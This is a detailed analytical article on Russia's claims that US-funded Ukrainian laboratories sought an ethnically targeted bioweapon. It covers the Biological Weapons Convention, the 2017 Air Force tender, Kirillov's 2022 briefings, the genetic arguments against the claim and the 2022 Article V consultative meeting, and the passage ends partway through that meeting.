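# Russian allegations of US "ethnic" bioweapons and their effect on the Biological Weapons Convention

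## The treaty, the laboratories and Putin's 2017 remark (1972 to 2021)

Since March 2022, Russia's Ministry of Defence has alleged that the United States collects human samples to build an ethnic bioweapon, a biological agent that would harm one ethnic group and spare others. The ministry made this claim as part of a wider allegation that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine were violating the treaty that bans biological weapons. Nobody has shown that an ethnic bioweapon exists. The suspicion predates the war, and President Vladimir Putin hinted at it in October 2017.

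The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 member states. Five of the treaty's 15 articles matter for this dispute.

### What the Convention bans, and why it has no inspectors

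Under Article I, each member state promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers weapons and equipment for delivering them. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs, so whether keeping a vial of anthrax is lawful depends on the purpose and the quantity. A public health laboratory may hold a culture to diagnose patients, and an army may work on vaccines and detectors. An ethnic bioweapon would plainly fall under the ban. Human tissue is neither an agent nor a toxin, so buying it would breach Article I only if the purchase were a step towards making such a weapon.

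Article IV obliges each state to prohibit and prevent banned work anywhere under its jurisdiction, so Ukraine is responsible for laboratories on its territory no matter who paid for the equipment. Article X, by contrast, gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. A programme in which one country helps another to diagnose disease is the sort of exchange its drafters had in mind.

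Articles V and VI of the treaty deal with suspected breaches. Under Article V, members agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem that arises over the treaty. Later conferences added a formal consultative meeting open to all members, which governments have called only twice, in 1997 over a Cuban complaint and in 2022. Article VI lets a state that finds another in breach submit a complaint, with evidence, to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States both hold a veto. The Council may then investigate, and treaty members have promised to cooperate if it does.

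The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union and its allies had long wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. They dropped that demand in March 1971, and by August Moscow and Washington had submitted identical drafts on biological weapons alone, neither of which provided for an inspectorate. Soviet leaders would hardly have admitted foreign inspectors during the Cold War, and American officials doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. The Soviet Union ran a large illegal weapons programme after signing.

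From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to the convention in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. The protocol was to be a legally binding supplement that gave members more confidence that others were complying. By July 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Toth, had cut a heavily bracketed 343-page draft to a 218-page compromise. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support the text and that no modification would save it. He argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), a US government bulletin from International Information Programs. The talks then collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse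 Following U.S. Rejection*.

*Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen, 2001) lists Russia among the governments that voiced disappointment. The talks might have failed anyway, since some states were refusing to agree to any text until they got their own demands, but Washington ended them. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported that the United States was the only country at the review conference that December that wanted to abolish the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Members still have only confidence-building measures, which are yearly declarations about laboratories and related activities that no outside body checks. If a government is accused of hiding weapons work in a clinic, neither it nor its accuser can call on treaty inspectors.

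### American money, Ukrainian laboratories

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its weapons sites and weapons scientists ended up scattered across new and poor countries. The United States responded that year with Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme to secure both. It began with nuclear weapons and soon took in chemical and biological ones. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, the fullest history of the Russian charges, describes the fear behind it: specialists who had lost their income and standing might sell what they knew. (Zanders has advised the Belgian and EU delegations at Convention meetings, so he is no neutral party, though he documents his account closely.)

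Russia was a partner in this work for two decades. In 1994 it joined the EU, Japan and the United States in founding a science centre in Moscow that paid former weapons experts for civilian research, and it announced its withdrawal only in 2010. A parallel centre operated in Kyiv. American defence officials also worked inside Russian-owned laboratories until 2014, according to *The Department of Defense's Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, a March 2022 fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Defense.

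The biological side grew quickly in the 2000s. Government Executive's *Defense agency's effort to secure Soviet pathogens grows* (2006) described work with Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan to move dangerous pathogens from old Soviet "antiplague" stations into fewer, safer places and to build a disease surveillance network in each country. Ukraine had joined on 29 August 2005, when its Ministry of Health signed an agreement with the Pentagon in Kyiv. Around that time, Barack Obama, then a US senator, toured the city's central epidemiological station. He warned afterwards that thieves could get at anthrax and cholera there because some storage areas had only thin padlocks and others had no protection.

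The terms are public in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Ukraine* (2005). The Pentagon would provide up to an initial $15 million in free equipment, training and services to institutes in Lviv, Odesa and Kyiv and to others that the ministry chose. Ukraine could use the aid only to stop pathogens, technology and expertise from spreading. It also agreed to consolidate its dangerous strains in central laboratories and keep them there.

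The agreement does not transfer any laboratory to American ownership or command, though some of its terms could arouse suspicion. Ukraine promised to send copies of dangerous strains to American laboratories on request and to share its surveillance data. The Pentagon could audit what it had supplied and take part in carrying out the contracts, and either side could mark information as sensitive and keep it from the public. The list of possible assistance includes "cooperative biological research", so the programme covered more than security and storage equipment. But the strains were to be sent for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", which is the Convention's own wording, and any donor would want audit rights over equipment it supplied for use near anthrax.

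By March 2022 the Pentagon had spent about $200 million on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites, according to its fact sheet. Ukraine's government owned and operated them. They tracked human and animal diseases, including COVID-19 and African swine fever, and American officials encouraged the scientists to publish. The only engagement with Ukraine's military involved mobile diagnostic laboratories. There were three of these, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency that runs the programme. These are the accused party's own figures, but the ownership claim fits the 2005 text. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Ukraine's health ministry ran the laboratories and the Americans provided technical support (Cercone 2022, *There are no US-run biolabs in Ukraine, contrary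 to social media posts*). The programme was also public. Zanders points out that the US embassy in Kyiv posted project descriptions online, that Congress discussed the funding in open hearings, and that Washington regularly reported its cooperation projects to other members of the Convention under Article X.

### Georgia first, then Ukraine

According to Zanders, the Russian campaign against these laboratories probably began in Georgia in early 2008, a few months before Russia invaded the country. It intensified in 2011, when a US-funded public health laboratory opened outside Tbilisi. Georgia later named the laboratory the Lugar Center, after Richard Lugar, the American senator who helped create Cooperative Threat Reduction. In April 2012 the head of Russia's consumer health agency, Gennady Onishchenko, accused Georgia of sabotaging Russia with swine fever.

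Georgia tried to answer the charges by letting foreign experts into the Lugar Center for a peer review visit. In December 2018, Georgia and Germany jointly reported on it to the Convention's members, but the charges continued. Zanders observes that the transparency efforts themselves became targets of disinformation, which suggests that more disclosure alone was never likely to settle the matter. He is less sure of Moscow's motives, but offers a partial explanation, that Putin wished to regain control over neighbours that were moving towards the EU and NATO.

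Similar stories about Ukraine followed. One of the earliest, from October 2013, attacked the construction of a high-containment laboratory at Merefa, near Kharkiv, and claimed that the Pentagon was shipping national pathogen collections to the United States for a weapons programme. An article from November 2014 described American laboratories as encircling Russia. From 2018 the Bulgarian blogger Dilyana Gaytandzhieva brought such claims to a larger audience with charts and copies of documents, some of which Russia later used in its official case. Zanders thinks that some of the documents may have come from the anti-plague station in Simferopol, in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014.

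These stories were about who might be making germs near Russia's borders. The idea that foreigners were collecting biological samples from Russians had a separate history. According to Gershkovich (2017), in the Moscow Times article *Is the U.S. Really Targeting Russians With Bio Weapons?* (3 November), Russia's customs service banned the export of human biological samples in 2007 after Nikolai Patrushev, then head of the FSB security service, took worries about biological weapons to Putin. An American purchase order revived the idea in 2017.

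### The tender of July 2017

The US Air Force posted a request for price quotes on a public procurement website on 19 July 2017, a date given in Stilwell's mostly joking *6 reasons the Air Force wants to get its hands on Russian DNA*. In the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Quote*, a contracting squadron in San Antonio, Texas, sought fresh frozen synovial tissue, which lines the joints, and ribonucleic acid (RNA), the molecule that cells copy from their active genes. Quotes were due by 27 July, and the samples were to be delivered to the 59th Medical Wing at Lackland Air Force Base.

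Russian journalists noticed the schedule of supplies. The Air Force wanted at least 12 RNA samples and 27 synovial samples, according to *'Combat Viruses'?* (2017), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, although Stilwell gives 12 of each. The donors had to be Russian and "Caucasian", which means white in American usage but which Russians tend to understand as "from the Caucasus". The Air Force would not consider tissue from Ukraine. Air Force Times' *How a Pentagon research project convinced Vladimir Putin of a coming biowar* (2017) recounts that some Russian outlets concluded the Americans wanted a weapon that would kill Russians and leave Ukrainians unharmed.

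That same month, an Air Force spokesman, Capt. Beau Downey, explained to reporters that the medical wing was looking for biomarkers of injury, molecules whose levels change when a joint is damaged. Such a study compares samples from patients with samples from healthy people. An American company had supplied the patient samples, which happened to be of Russian origin. The comparison samples therefore had to be Russian too, because otherwise a difference between the groups might reflect ancestry or living conditions rather than injury. Downey repeated in Meduza's *Hey, Putin, the Pentagon says it needs Russian biomaterials for medical research* (2017) that the patient samples had included some collected in Russia.

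The explanation is fairly plausible. The listing had specified "normal human" tissue before anyone demanded a justification, and a control group needs normal tissue. A weapons designer would also learn very little about a population of more than 140 million from a few dozen samples, and an open tender would be an odd choice for a secret programme. The need to match the first set would explain why the buyer turned away donors of any other origin, but Downey's remarks to Air Force Times and Meduza do not explain why the buyer singled out Ukraine.

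### Putin's remark and the replies

The story had faded by the autumn. On 30 October, Putin chaired a meeting of his human rights council. Council member Igor Borisov complained that polling-station video had been viewed some 950,000 times from foreign internet addresses, and worried about where the images of Russian voters might end up. According to Kremlin.ru's transcript, *Meeting of Council for Civil Society and Human Rights* (2017), Putin replied that images were not so bad, and asked whether Borisov knew that "biological material is collected all over the country, from different ethnic groups". Before moving on, he asked why it was being collected, said that "they" did it purposefully and professionally, and advised treating the matter without fear.

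Putin did not name a country or organisation, or mention a weapon. He also did not refer to the Air Force tender, which fits his words poorly because it sought samples from one group and he spoke of many. Journalists connected his remark to the tender, which is plausible but remains an inference. By the next day, however, *Why do they need our biomaterials?* (2017), on the Russian science portal Eternal Youth, had reported that Putin asked why the United States was collecting the samples.

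In TASS's *Putin gets proof of biomaterial collection attempts from special services* (2017), Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the information came from Russia's security services and that "emissaries" of non-governmental organisations and other bodies were collecting the material. He published no evidence. Franz Klintsevich, deputy head of the defence committee in the upper house of parliament, wrote that somebody was undoubtedly working out scenarios for a biological war on Russia, though he was not asserting that anyone was preparing one.

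Onishchenko, by then a member of the lower house, was less restrained. He said the collection of Russians' fluids, organs and tissues proved that the United States had never stopped its offensive military programme. He added that a belt of biological warfare facilities surrounded Russia in Georgia, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Ukraine, linking the old allegation about laboratories to the new one about samples. He dismissed the Air Force's account as a clumsy cover story. He also told the news outlet RBC that a government bill on biological security could reach parliament by December. The Russian Reader's *Sovereign Xenophobic Biopower* includes a translation of RBC's report.

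Russian scientists were scathing about Putin's remark. Mikhail Gelfand, a bioinformatician at Moscow State University, said that someone had deceived Putin. He noted that the tender concerned only Russians and looked like research into the genetics of joint disease. He called talk of genetic weapons a disgusting lie, because people are too alike for a weapon to single out a race. He allowed that someone might, at enormous cost, design a weapon against a tiny group that had not mixed with outsiders for a thousand years, such as the inhabitants of the Andaman Islands. But there are simpler ways to kill such a group, and Russians are not one.

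Speculation about how such a weapon might work centred on RNA interference, a natural process in which short pieces of RNA switch off a matching gene. In theory, a weapon could use it to disable a gene in its victims. Konstantin Severinov, a molecular biologist at the Skolkovo Institute and Rutgers University, told Gershkovich that this would require a genetic marker carried by everyone in the target group and no one outside it. He said no such marker exists in a large country with a long history of mixing. Mikhail Davydov, whom Gershkovich identified as head of the Russian Academy of Medical Sciences, said the collecting itself was not new, because Russia and other countries had been sending each other samples for twenty years.

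Much of the Russian public treated Putin's remark as a joke, and Global Voices, an international network of bloggers, collected the memes. Even LifeNews, an outlet that some people link to the security services, ended a long article headed "Genetic weapon against Russia" by telling readers not to worry, because if anyone was collecting samples, it was for science.

The Lugar Center faced renewed accusations in 2018. In 2021, Cercone writes, Russia and China began spreading the claim that there were American biolabs along both countries' borders, insinuating that the United States had unleashed COVID-19.

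## The Ministry of Defence briefings and the evidence for an ethnic weapon (2022 to 2024)

Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Russian embassy in Bosnia and Herzegovina posted that the United States had stuffed Ukraine with laboratories, which might have been studying how to eliminate Russians "on a genetic level". Hanna Shelest and John Parachini quote the post in UA: Ukraine Analytica's *Disinformation* (2023). The Russian Ministry of Defence soon took the lead in making such claims. Its main speaker, Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, commanded the troops that protect Russian forces against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and gave briefings on American biological work until his death in December 2024.

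### The briefings of March 2022

Kirillov's briefing on 7 March dealt mostly with germs, but he also said that Ukraine had sent several thousand serum samples from patients to the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, an American military laboratory, on the pretext of work on COVID-19. Serum is the fluid that remains after blood clots, and doctors test it for antibodies, the proteins the body makes in response to infection. Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, circulated the texts of this briefing and the next one to other governments (Nebenzia (2022), in *Letter dated 11 March 2022 from the Permanent Representative*).

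Kirillov made the central allegation on 10 March. He first said that Ukraine's Public Health Centre had sent 350 containers of serum to the Doherty Institute in Australia, supposedly to measure antibodies. He also said that the Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine in Hamburg had received 1,000 serum samples under a German-funded project on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever and hantaviruses. He then said, in the Russian Defence Ministry's English text, that it was "highly likely" that one aim of the United States and its allies was to create "bioagents capable of selectively targeting different ethnic populations". He cited no document that mentioned such an agent and based his argument entirely on the movement of the samples.

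Two weeks later, on 24 March, Kirillov raised his total to about 16,000 biological samples, TASS reported, and said more than 10,000 of them had gone to the Lugar Center in Georgia. He said a project called UP-8 had tested 4,000 Ukrainian servicemen for antibodies to hantaviruses and another 400 for antibodies to Crimean-Congo fever. His theory had changed too, and he now thought the likely purpose was to find the agents most dangerous to the population of a particular region. This claim concerns immunity, which depends heavily on the infections people have already had, and it would apply to everyone living in the region whatever their ancestry. He also warned that "sensitive genetic information" was leaving the country.

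The Russian Defence Ministry later itemised some of the shipments in its August 2024 slides, *Exporting biological materials of Ukrainian citizens abroad*. The slides list three batches of serum from 2017, of 4,800, 5,000 and 5,000 vials, which would account for most of the 16,000. They also list the 350 Australian containers (2018), 773 nasal swabs from COVID-19 testing and 228 blood swabs (both 2021). Laboratories often divide one donor's serum among several vials, so the vial counts do not show how many people were sampled.

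Serum is also a poor choice for studying ancestry, because clotting and spinning remove the white cells, which contain nearly all of the DNA in blood. Researchers would normally ask for whole blood or saliva to look for inherited differences between peoples, and for serum to find out how many people had been exposed to a virus. The swabs do carry some human cells, but health services around the world were collecting millions of swabs in 2021.

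### Who first said "Slavic"

Many reports of the allegation describe a weapon against "Slavic DNA", but they differ on where the phrase came from. VOA's *The New Fantastical Twist on Russia's Bogus Bioweapons Allegations*, a fact-check by the US government's international broadcaster, quotes Kirillov only on "various ethnic groups". It traces "Slavic DNA" to a tweet of 10 March by @ASBMilitary, a pro-Kremlin account with more than 200,000 followers that Twitter later suspended. On that evidence, the reference to Slavs came from the tweet rather than from Kirillov.

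Kirillov had used the word "Slavic" three days before the tweet. TASS quoted him on 7 March as saying that the patients whose serum went to Walter Reed belonged "in the first place" to the "Slavic ethnos". On 10 March he went further and described the Hamburg donors as "exclusively" Slavic. His next sentence was about agents that select by ethnicity. He said "Slavic" about the people who gave samples and "different ethnic populations" about the people whom a weapon might harm. He left his listeners to make the connection that the tweet stated.

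The ministry's texts of the two briefings do not contain the phrase "Slavic DNA", although The Intercept (2022), an American news site, attributed it to Kirillov in connection with the Australian samples. Kirillov did not keep returning to the theme. *Briefing by Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov*, from March 2023, and *Briefing by Chief of Nuclear, Chemical, and Biological Protection Troops* (2023), from October, when he was turning his attention to Africa, do not mention Slavs or an ethnic weapon.

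Ukraine's population explains the ethnic label on the Hamburg samples. The donors came from different regions of the country. In the 2001 census, 78% of residents called themselves Ukrainian and 17% Russian, both Slavic peoples, so almost any set of blood samples from Ukraine would be overwhelmingly Slavic even if nobody chose the donors by ancestry.

### What the documents were

Kirillov showed papers, and outsiders could check some of them, including those on the Hamburg project. The Bernhard Nocht Institute told The Intercept that it had worked with Ukrainian health officials for six years to measure how common antibodies to various infectious diseases were in the region, so that Ukraine could eventually do the testing itself. This is the institute's own account, but it fits the kind of sample and the diseases that Kirillov named.

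Kirillov also said that participants in project R-781 were considering bats as carriers of potential biological weapons agents. According to The Intercept, the paper on the screen behind him proposed that an expert from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) work with a veterinary specialist in Kharkiv and a researcher in Tbilisi. They would test bats in Ukraine and Georgia for bacteria and viruses, including coronaviruses, and sequence what they found. Public health agencies monitor bats because they carry viruses that infect people. The CDC said that the project never received funding and never began.

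The first documents Moscow released concerned the destruction of pathogens. On 6 March the defence ministry's spokesman, Igor Konashenkov, said that Ukrainian laboratories had hurriedly destroyed plague, anthrax, cholera and other lethal agents to hide a weapons programme. He also published the Ukrainian health ministry's instruction to destroy them and records from laboratories in Kharkiv and Poltava.

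Eugene Lewitin, a geneticist trained in Moscow, was among the Russian biologists who read the lists of strains. He wrote in an open letter that the lists contained no particularly dangerous strains, only those common in microbiological and epidemiological laboratories. More than 800 people signed the letter, which urged Russian journalists to stop repeating the claim. Lewitin also pointed out that, according to the paperwork, some of the strains had come from Russian laboratories, and he called the idea of special "DNA of the Slavs" nonsense that echoed Nazi propaganda.

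Nine Russian-speaking biologists in Russia, Belarus, Sweden and France separately checked the same papers, and Olga Pettersson, a specialist in genome sequencing, published their findings. They counted 40 destroyed test tubes in Kharkiv and 24 in Poltava, and found no plague, anthrax or cholera. They wrote that a weapons programme would need a far larger collection, and agreed with Lewitin that a bacterium specific to one nationality was impossible on evolutionary grounds. Those still living in Russia and Belarus took a serious risk by speaking.

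The biologists' count covers Kharkiv and Poltava but not Lviv, where Kirillov said a laboratory had destroyed five containers of plague bacteria and 30 of the bacteria that cause tularemia. However, the 2005 agreement had named an institute in Lviv for aid because it held dangerous germs. Russian troops were advancing, which would explain the haste, and the World Health Organization confirmed that it had told Ukrainian laboratories to destroy dangerous samples to keep them from escaping.

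The Russian news site RuBaltic thought Moscow had reason for concern, but wrote on 10 March that the papers contained nothing "criminal" and that having pathogens in a laboratory was hardly proof of illegal aims. It added that information about the American-funded laboratories had long been public. SSPC's *'Russia-USA-Ukraine' Chemical and Biological (Dis)information* (2023), a collection of Russian statements and press reports, includes a translation of the article.

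### From samples to experiments

On 31 March Kirillov turned from the export of blood to alleged experiments on the donors. He cited a decision on project UP-8, signed by the head of a Ukrainian ethics committee on 12 June 2019. He said it confirmed that the research carried unknown risks to participants and that their identities were concealed. Minor incidents were to be reported to an American bioethics committee within 72 hours, and serious ones, including deaths, within 24.

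Kirillov acknowledged in the same briefing that the UP-8 research programme involved "only a standard blood sampling procedure". Nebenzia (2022) sent the text to the UN in *Letter dated 1 April 2022 from the Permanent Representative*. Kirillov asked why anyone would plan for deaths in such a study, but ethics committees routinely require prompt reports of any participant's death, whatever the cause, and researchers conceal names to protect medical privacy. He also said he could not rule out that researchers had secretly infected the volunteers, but he named no volunteer who had fallen ill.

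In January 2022 Dilyana Gaytandzhieva, a Bulgarian blogger whose work Russia had drawn on before, had already alleged that the Pentagon was experimenting on Ukrainian and Georgian soldiers. In *Russian State-Sponsored Amplification of Bio Lab Disinformation Amid War in Ukraine* (2022), the American security company Recorded Future traced her case to a 10-millilitre blood test for antibodies to 14 pathogens and a clause about reporting volunteers' deaths, usually within 48 hours. Pro-Russian outlets and the state channel Russia 24 were carrying her report before the invasion began.

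Konstantin Kosachev and Irina Yarovaya, who led a Russian parliamentary inquiry into the laboratories, said in July that the blood of captured Ukrainian soldiers showed signs of hepatitis A, West Nile fever and drugs. Yarovaya spoke of a system for turning soldiers into brutal and deadly monsters. The geneticist Kirill Volkov told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that hepatitis A was quite typical of Ukraine and that West Nile fever also occurred in southern Russia. He called the politicians' statements about American biological attacks exaggerated.

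On 4 August Kirillov reported that prisoners' blood contained high concentrations of antibiotics and immune markers of contact with West Nile virus and a hantavirus that causes fever. Soldiers take antibiotics for wounds and infections, and men living in trenches are exposed to the mosquitoes and rodents that spread these viruses. Immune markers are evidence of exposure to a virus, but they cannot show that somebody administered it.

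Kirillov also said that Western companies had tested unregistered drugs on local people at a clinic in Rubizhne, in the Luhansk region. Drugs in clinical trials are often unregistered, because companies run trials to get them approved. His complaints about low pay and weak oversight may have been valid, but they concern medical ethics rather than biological weapons. He said that the clinic could easily have hidden deaths, but gave no example. In the same briefing he suggested that the United States had helped to create COVID-19, and endorsed Venezuela's claim that Americans had assassinated Hugo Chávez with a cancer-causing drug.

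On 30 January 2023 Kirillov said that Russian troops had secured more than 20,000 documents and related materials and had interviewed witnesses, according to Sputnik's *Russian Military Has Gotten Its Hands on Over 20,000 Docs* (2023). Two fact-checks, by the Georgian site Myth Detector and by VOA (2024), wrongly date this briefing to January 2022, before Russia invaded. As a result, VOA cites the biologists' petition of March 2022 as an examination of the 20,000 documents, although the biologists had seen only the first few papers.

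Another rebuttal, Veridica's *WAR PROPAGANDA*, overstates its case by claiming that Russia never made any of its evidence public, since Nebenzia's letters to the UN include links to the ministry's files. Still, the number of documents does not show what they contain, because a health programme that ran for 17 years across 46 sites would produce many invoices, training manuals and test results. In the briefing texts from 2022 and 2023, Kirillov never quoted a document that set out a plan to harm an ethnic group.

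### Could a weapon tell Russians from Ukrainians?

A weapon that harmed one people and spared another would need a genetic marker of the kind Konstantin Severinov described in 2017, carried by everyone in the target group and nobody else.

Most human genetic variation lies within populations rather than between them. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin estimated that about 85% of human genetic diversity lies among individuals in the same population, about 8% between populations within what he called a race, and about 6% between races. In 2002 Noah Rosenberg and colleagues used different markers to compare people from 52 populations worldwide, and put the share within populations at 93 to 95%. On average, two people from the same Russian town therefore differ genetically almost as much as two people from different populations.

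Russians and Ukrainians are especially hard to separate genetically. In a 2015 study of peoples who speak Slavic and Baltic languages, Alena Kushniarevich and colleagues found Ukrainians genetically close to Belarusians and to Russians from central and southern Russia, with northern Russians somewhat distinct. Such neighbours differ mostly in how common a given genetic marker is.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of a targeted people and 50% of a neighbouring people carry a certain marker, and that a weapon harms only carriers. Among 1,000 people from each group, it would harm 600 of the intended victims, miss the other 400, and harm 500 of the neighbours. Of the 1,100 casualties, 45% would belong to the group the attacker meant to spare.

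Scientists gave similar reasons in 2022 for dismissing Kirillov's claim. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, Oliver Jones of RMIT University in Melbourne called it science fiction because people are too genetically similar. He overstated his case in saying that DNA cannot reveal which country a person comes from. Researchers can often make a good guess by adding up small differences in the frequency of many genetic markers. But the result is only a probability about someone's ancestry, and it does not mean that all Russians have some genetic feature that all Ukrainians lack.

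Some serious researchers and politicians think group-targeted weapons could become feasible. In 2019 the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk warned that, in a particularly bad case, somebody might build a weapon to target an ethnic group by its genetic profile. In July 2022 Jason Crow, a member of the US House Intelligence Committee, warned Americans against giving their DNA to private testing companies, because buyers of the data might use it to develop weapons against particular groups or individuals. Kirillov quoted Crow as support in his August briefing. The case for feasibility rests on cheaper biotechnology and larger genetic databases. It does not require a perfect genetic marker, because an attacker might be content to harm one group more than another.

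Better technology would not remove the statistical obstacle, however. A larger database would measure more exactly how many Ukrainians carry a marker, but it would not change that number. If half of them carry it, an attacker who accepted that result would have little reason to prefer an ethnic weapon to an ordinary one. The warning applies more strongly to the tiny, isolated peoples that Mikhail Gelfand made an exception for in 2017 than to Russians. The alleged plan would also have been reckless for Ukraine, because most Ukrainians are Slavs too.

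A government might still try to develop such a weapon, and the attempt would breach Article I of the Convention even if it had no chance of working. The genetics alone therefore cannot disprove the allegation against the United States. Crow's warning is not evidence for it either, since he was describing what somebody might do with commercial DNA data. Proof of an attempt would have to come from records of the work, but Kirillov's papers were about antibodies, bats and the disposal of test tubes.

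### Kirillov's death

On 17 December 2024 a bomb hidden in an electric scooter killed Kirillov and his assistant outside an apartment building in Moscow. Unnamed Ukrainian officials told reporters that Ukraine's security service had carried out the attack and called him a legitimate target, citing the use of chemical weapons. Ukrainian prosecutors had charged him the day before over an estimated 4,800 chemical attacks on Ukrainian troops, and Britain had sanctioned him in October over the use of the choking agent chloropicrin, as VOA's *Moscow leverages killing of Russian general to spread conspiracy theories* (2024) reports.

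Putin called the killing an act of terrorism. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, presented Kirillov as the man who had exposed Western crimes. On 18 December she said he had uncovered American laboratories in Ukraine that developed agents for "selectively targeting people belonging to specific ethnic groups, including Slavs". She went further than Kirillov had in March 2022, when he called creating such agents a highly likely aim and used "Slavic" only to describe the blood donors.

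## The Article V meeting and the Article VI complaint (March to November 2022)

Russia took its charges to the UN Security Council on 11 March 2022, the day after Kirillov's briefing on ethnic targeting, and again on 18 March and 13 May. The Council took no action. Russia then used both of the Convention's procedures for suspected breaches, requesting a consultative meeting under Article V in June and filing a complaint under Article VI in October.

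### What the UN knew

At the first Council meeting, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, said the UN was "not aware of any biological weapons programmes" (Nakamitsu, *High Representatives briefing to the Security Council*, 2022). On 18 March she added that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical or operational capacity to investigate (UN Security Council, *Threats to international peace and security*, verbatim record, 2022). Her deputy repeated both points in May.

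Albania's ambassador cited the UN's lack of knowledge as grounds for dismissing the charges. Nebenzia objected that the UN knew only what governments declared about themselves on the yearly forms for confidence-building measures, and that Washington and Kyiv had left out the disputed projects. He had a point, because an office that cannot inspect laboratories would be unlikely to know about a secret programme, though its lack of knowledge was not evidence for Russia's case. The forms ask each government about facilities on its own territory, which helps to explain why the American ones did not cover Ukraine.

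Nebenzia brought the ethnic theory before the Council on 11 March, when he repeated Kirillov's claim about the serum sent to Walter Reed. In the English text of his speech in Consortium News' *UN Security Council on Ukraine's Bio Research* (2022), he added that such samples could "theoretically" help create agents that target ethnic groups. The United Nations summary omits "theoretically", and in it he appears to say that such agents already exist. In his main statements on 18 March and 13 May, he complained about exported serum but did not mention the ethnic theory.

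In May he announced that Russia would use Articles V and VI. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine*, a briefing paper published that September, criticised Russia for going to the Security Council first, when states normally consult one another before doing so. It also noted that Russia had won no substantive support at the UN by then. However, Nakamitsu had encouraged governments at the first meeting to use the treaty's procedures, so Russia was also following her advice.

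### How an Article V meeting works

A government that wants a consultative meeting sends its request to the Convention's depositaries, the states that look after the treaty's formalities, which are Russia, Britain and the United States. Under rules that members agreed in 1991, an informal meeting to settle the arrangements follows within 30 days and the formal meeting within 60. The states that attend share the cost, as UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) explains. (UNIDIR is the UN's disarmament research institute.)

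The only precedent was from 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, over its territory. Washington called the charge outrageous. Each side had 30 minutes to present its case, and 13 governments later sent in written observations. Some saw no causal link between the alleged release and the infestation, and others were undecided. The final report said that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. The process took six months. UNIDIR nonetheless counts it as a procedural success, since both governments were able to present their views and Cuba did not take the matter further.

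Russia sent its request on 29 June 2022 to Britain, the only depositary that was neither accuser nor accused. Russia asked for a meeting from 18 to 22 July, according to The Trench's *Maintaining treaty integrity*, but the informal meeting did not take place until 27 July. The formal meeting opened on 26 August, 58 days after the request, with a short procedural session. Delegates returned to Geneva to discuss the substance from 5 to 9 September. György Molnár of Hungary chaired the formal meeting.

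The sessions were private, with no broadcast or summary record, but governments could publish their own papers, and more than 70 are available. The official record of the 1997 meeting consists of a procedural report and a follow-up letter.

### Four charges and the answers

According to Lentzos's chapter *Biological weapon allegations* in the 2023 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Russia concentrated on four issues: an American patent, Ukraine's pathogen collections, a drone with a spraying system, and Pentagon funding.

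The March 2015 patent was for a drone that releases infected mosquitoes. Russia argued in *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022) that American law requires a complete description of an actual machine, so the device must already exist and be ready to manufacture. The United States replied that a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but does not authorise anyone to make it (Quinn, 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*). It added that Russia had issued similar patents, and it suggested talks on how governments should handle such applications.

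Russia's inference was wrong, because an applicant for a US patent must describe an invention well enough for others to build it but need not have built one. *Toxic mosquito aerial release system* (2015) named an individual, S. Mill Calvert, as the inventor and had no evident connection with Ukraine. But a government that has promised to prevent biological weapons should explain itself when it grants a patent on a way of delivering them, so the offer of talks was sensible.

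Russia based its charge about pathogens mainly on an inspection of the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Institute in Odesa. The Russian Federation's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022) lists 654 strains there: 422 of cholera, 189 of tularemia, 32 of anthrax and 11 of brucellosis. Russia argued that these quantities had no peaceful justification, since the diseases had not been getting worse in Ukraine and the institute had done only three research studies in 2018. It also complained that the Pentagon prioritized potential weapons agents over measles and rubella.

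According to the State Department statement *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Price, 2022), the American and Ukrainian experts explained that the assistance supported public health facilities, laboratory safety and security, and disease surveillance. Zanders notes that Ukraine had also described its work on highly contagious pathogens in papers for earlier Convention meetings.

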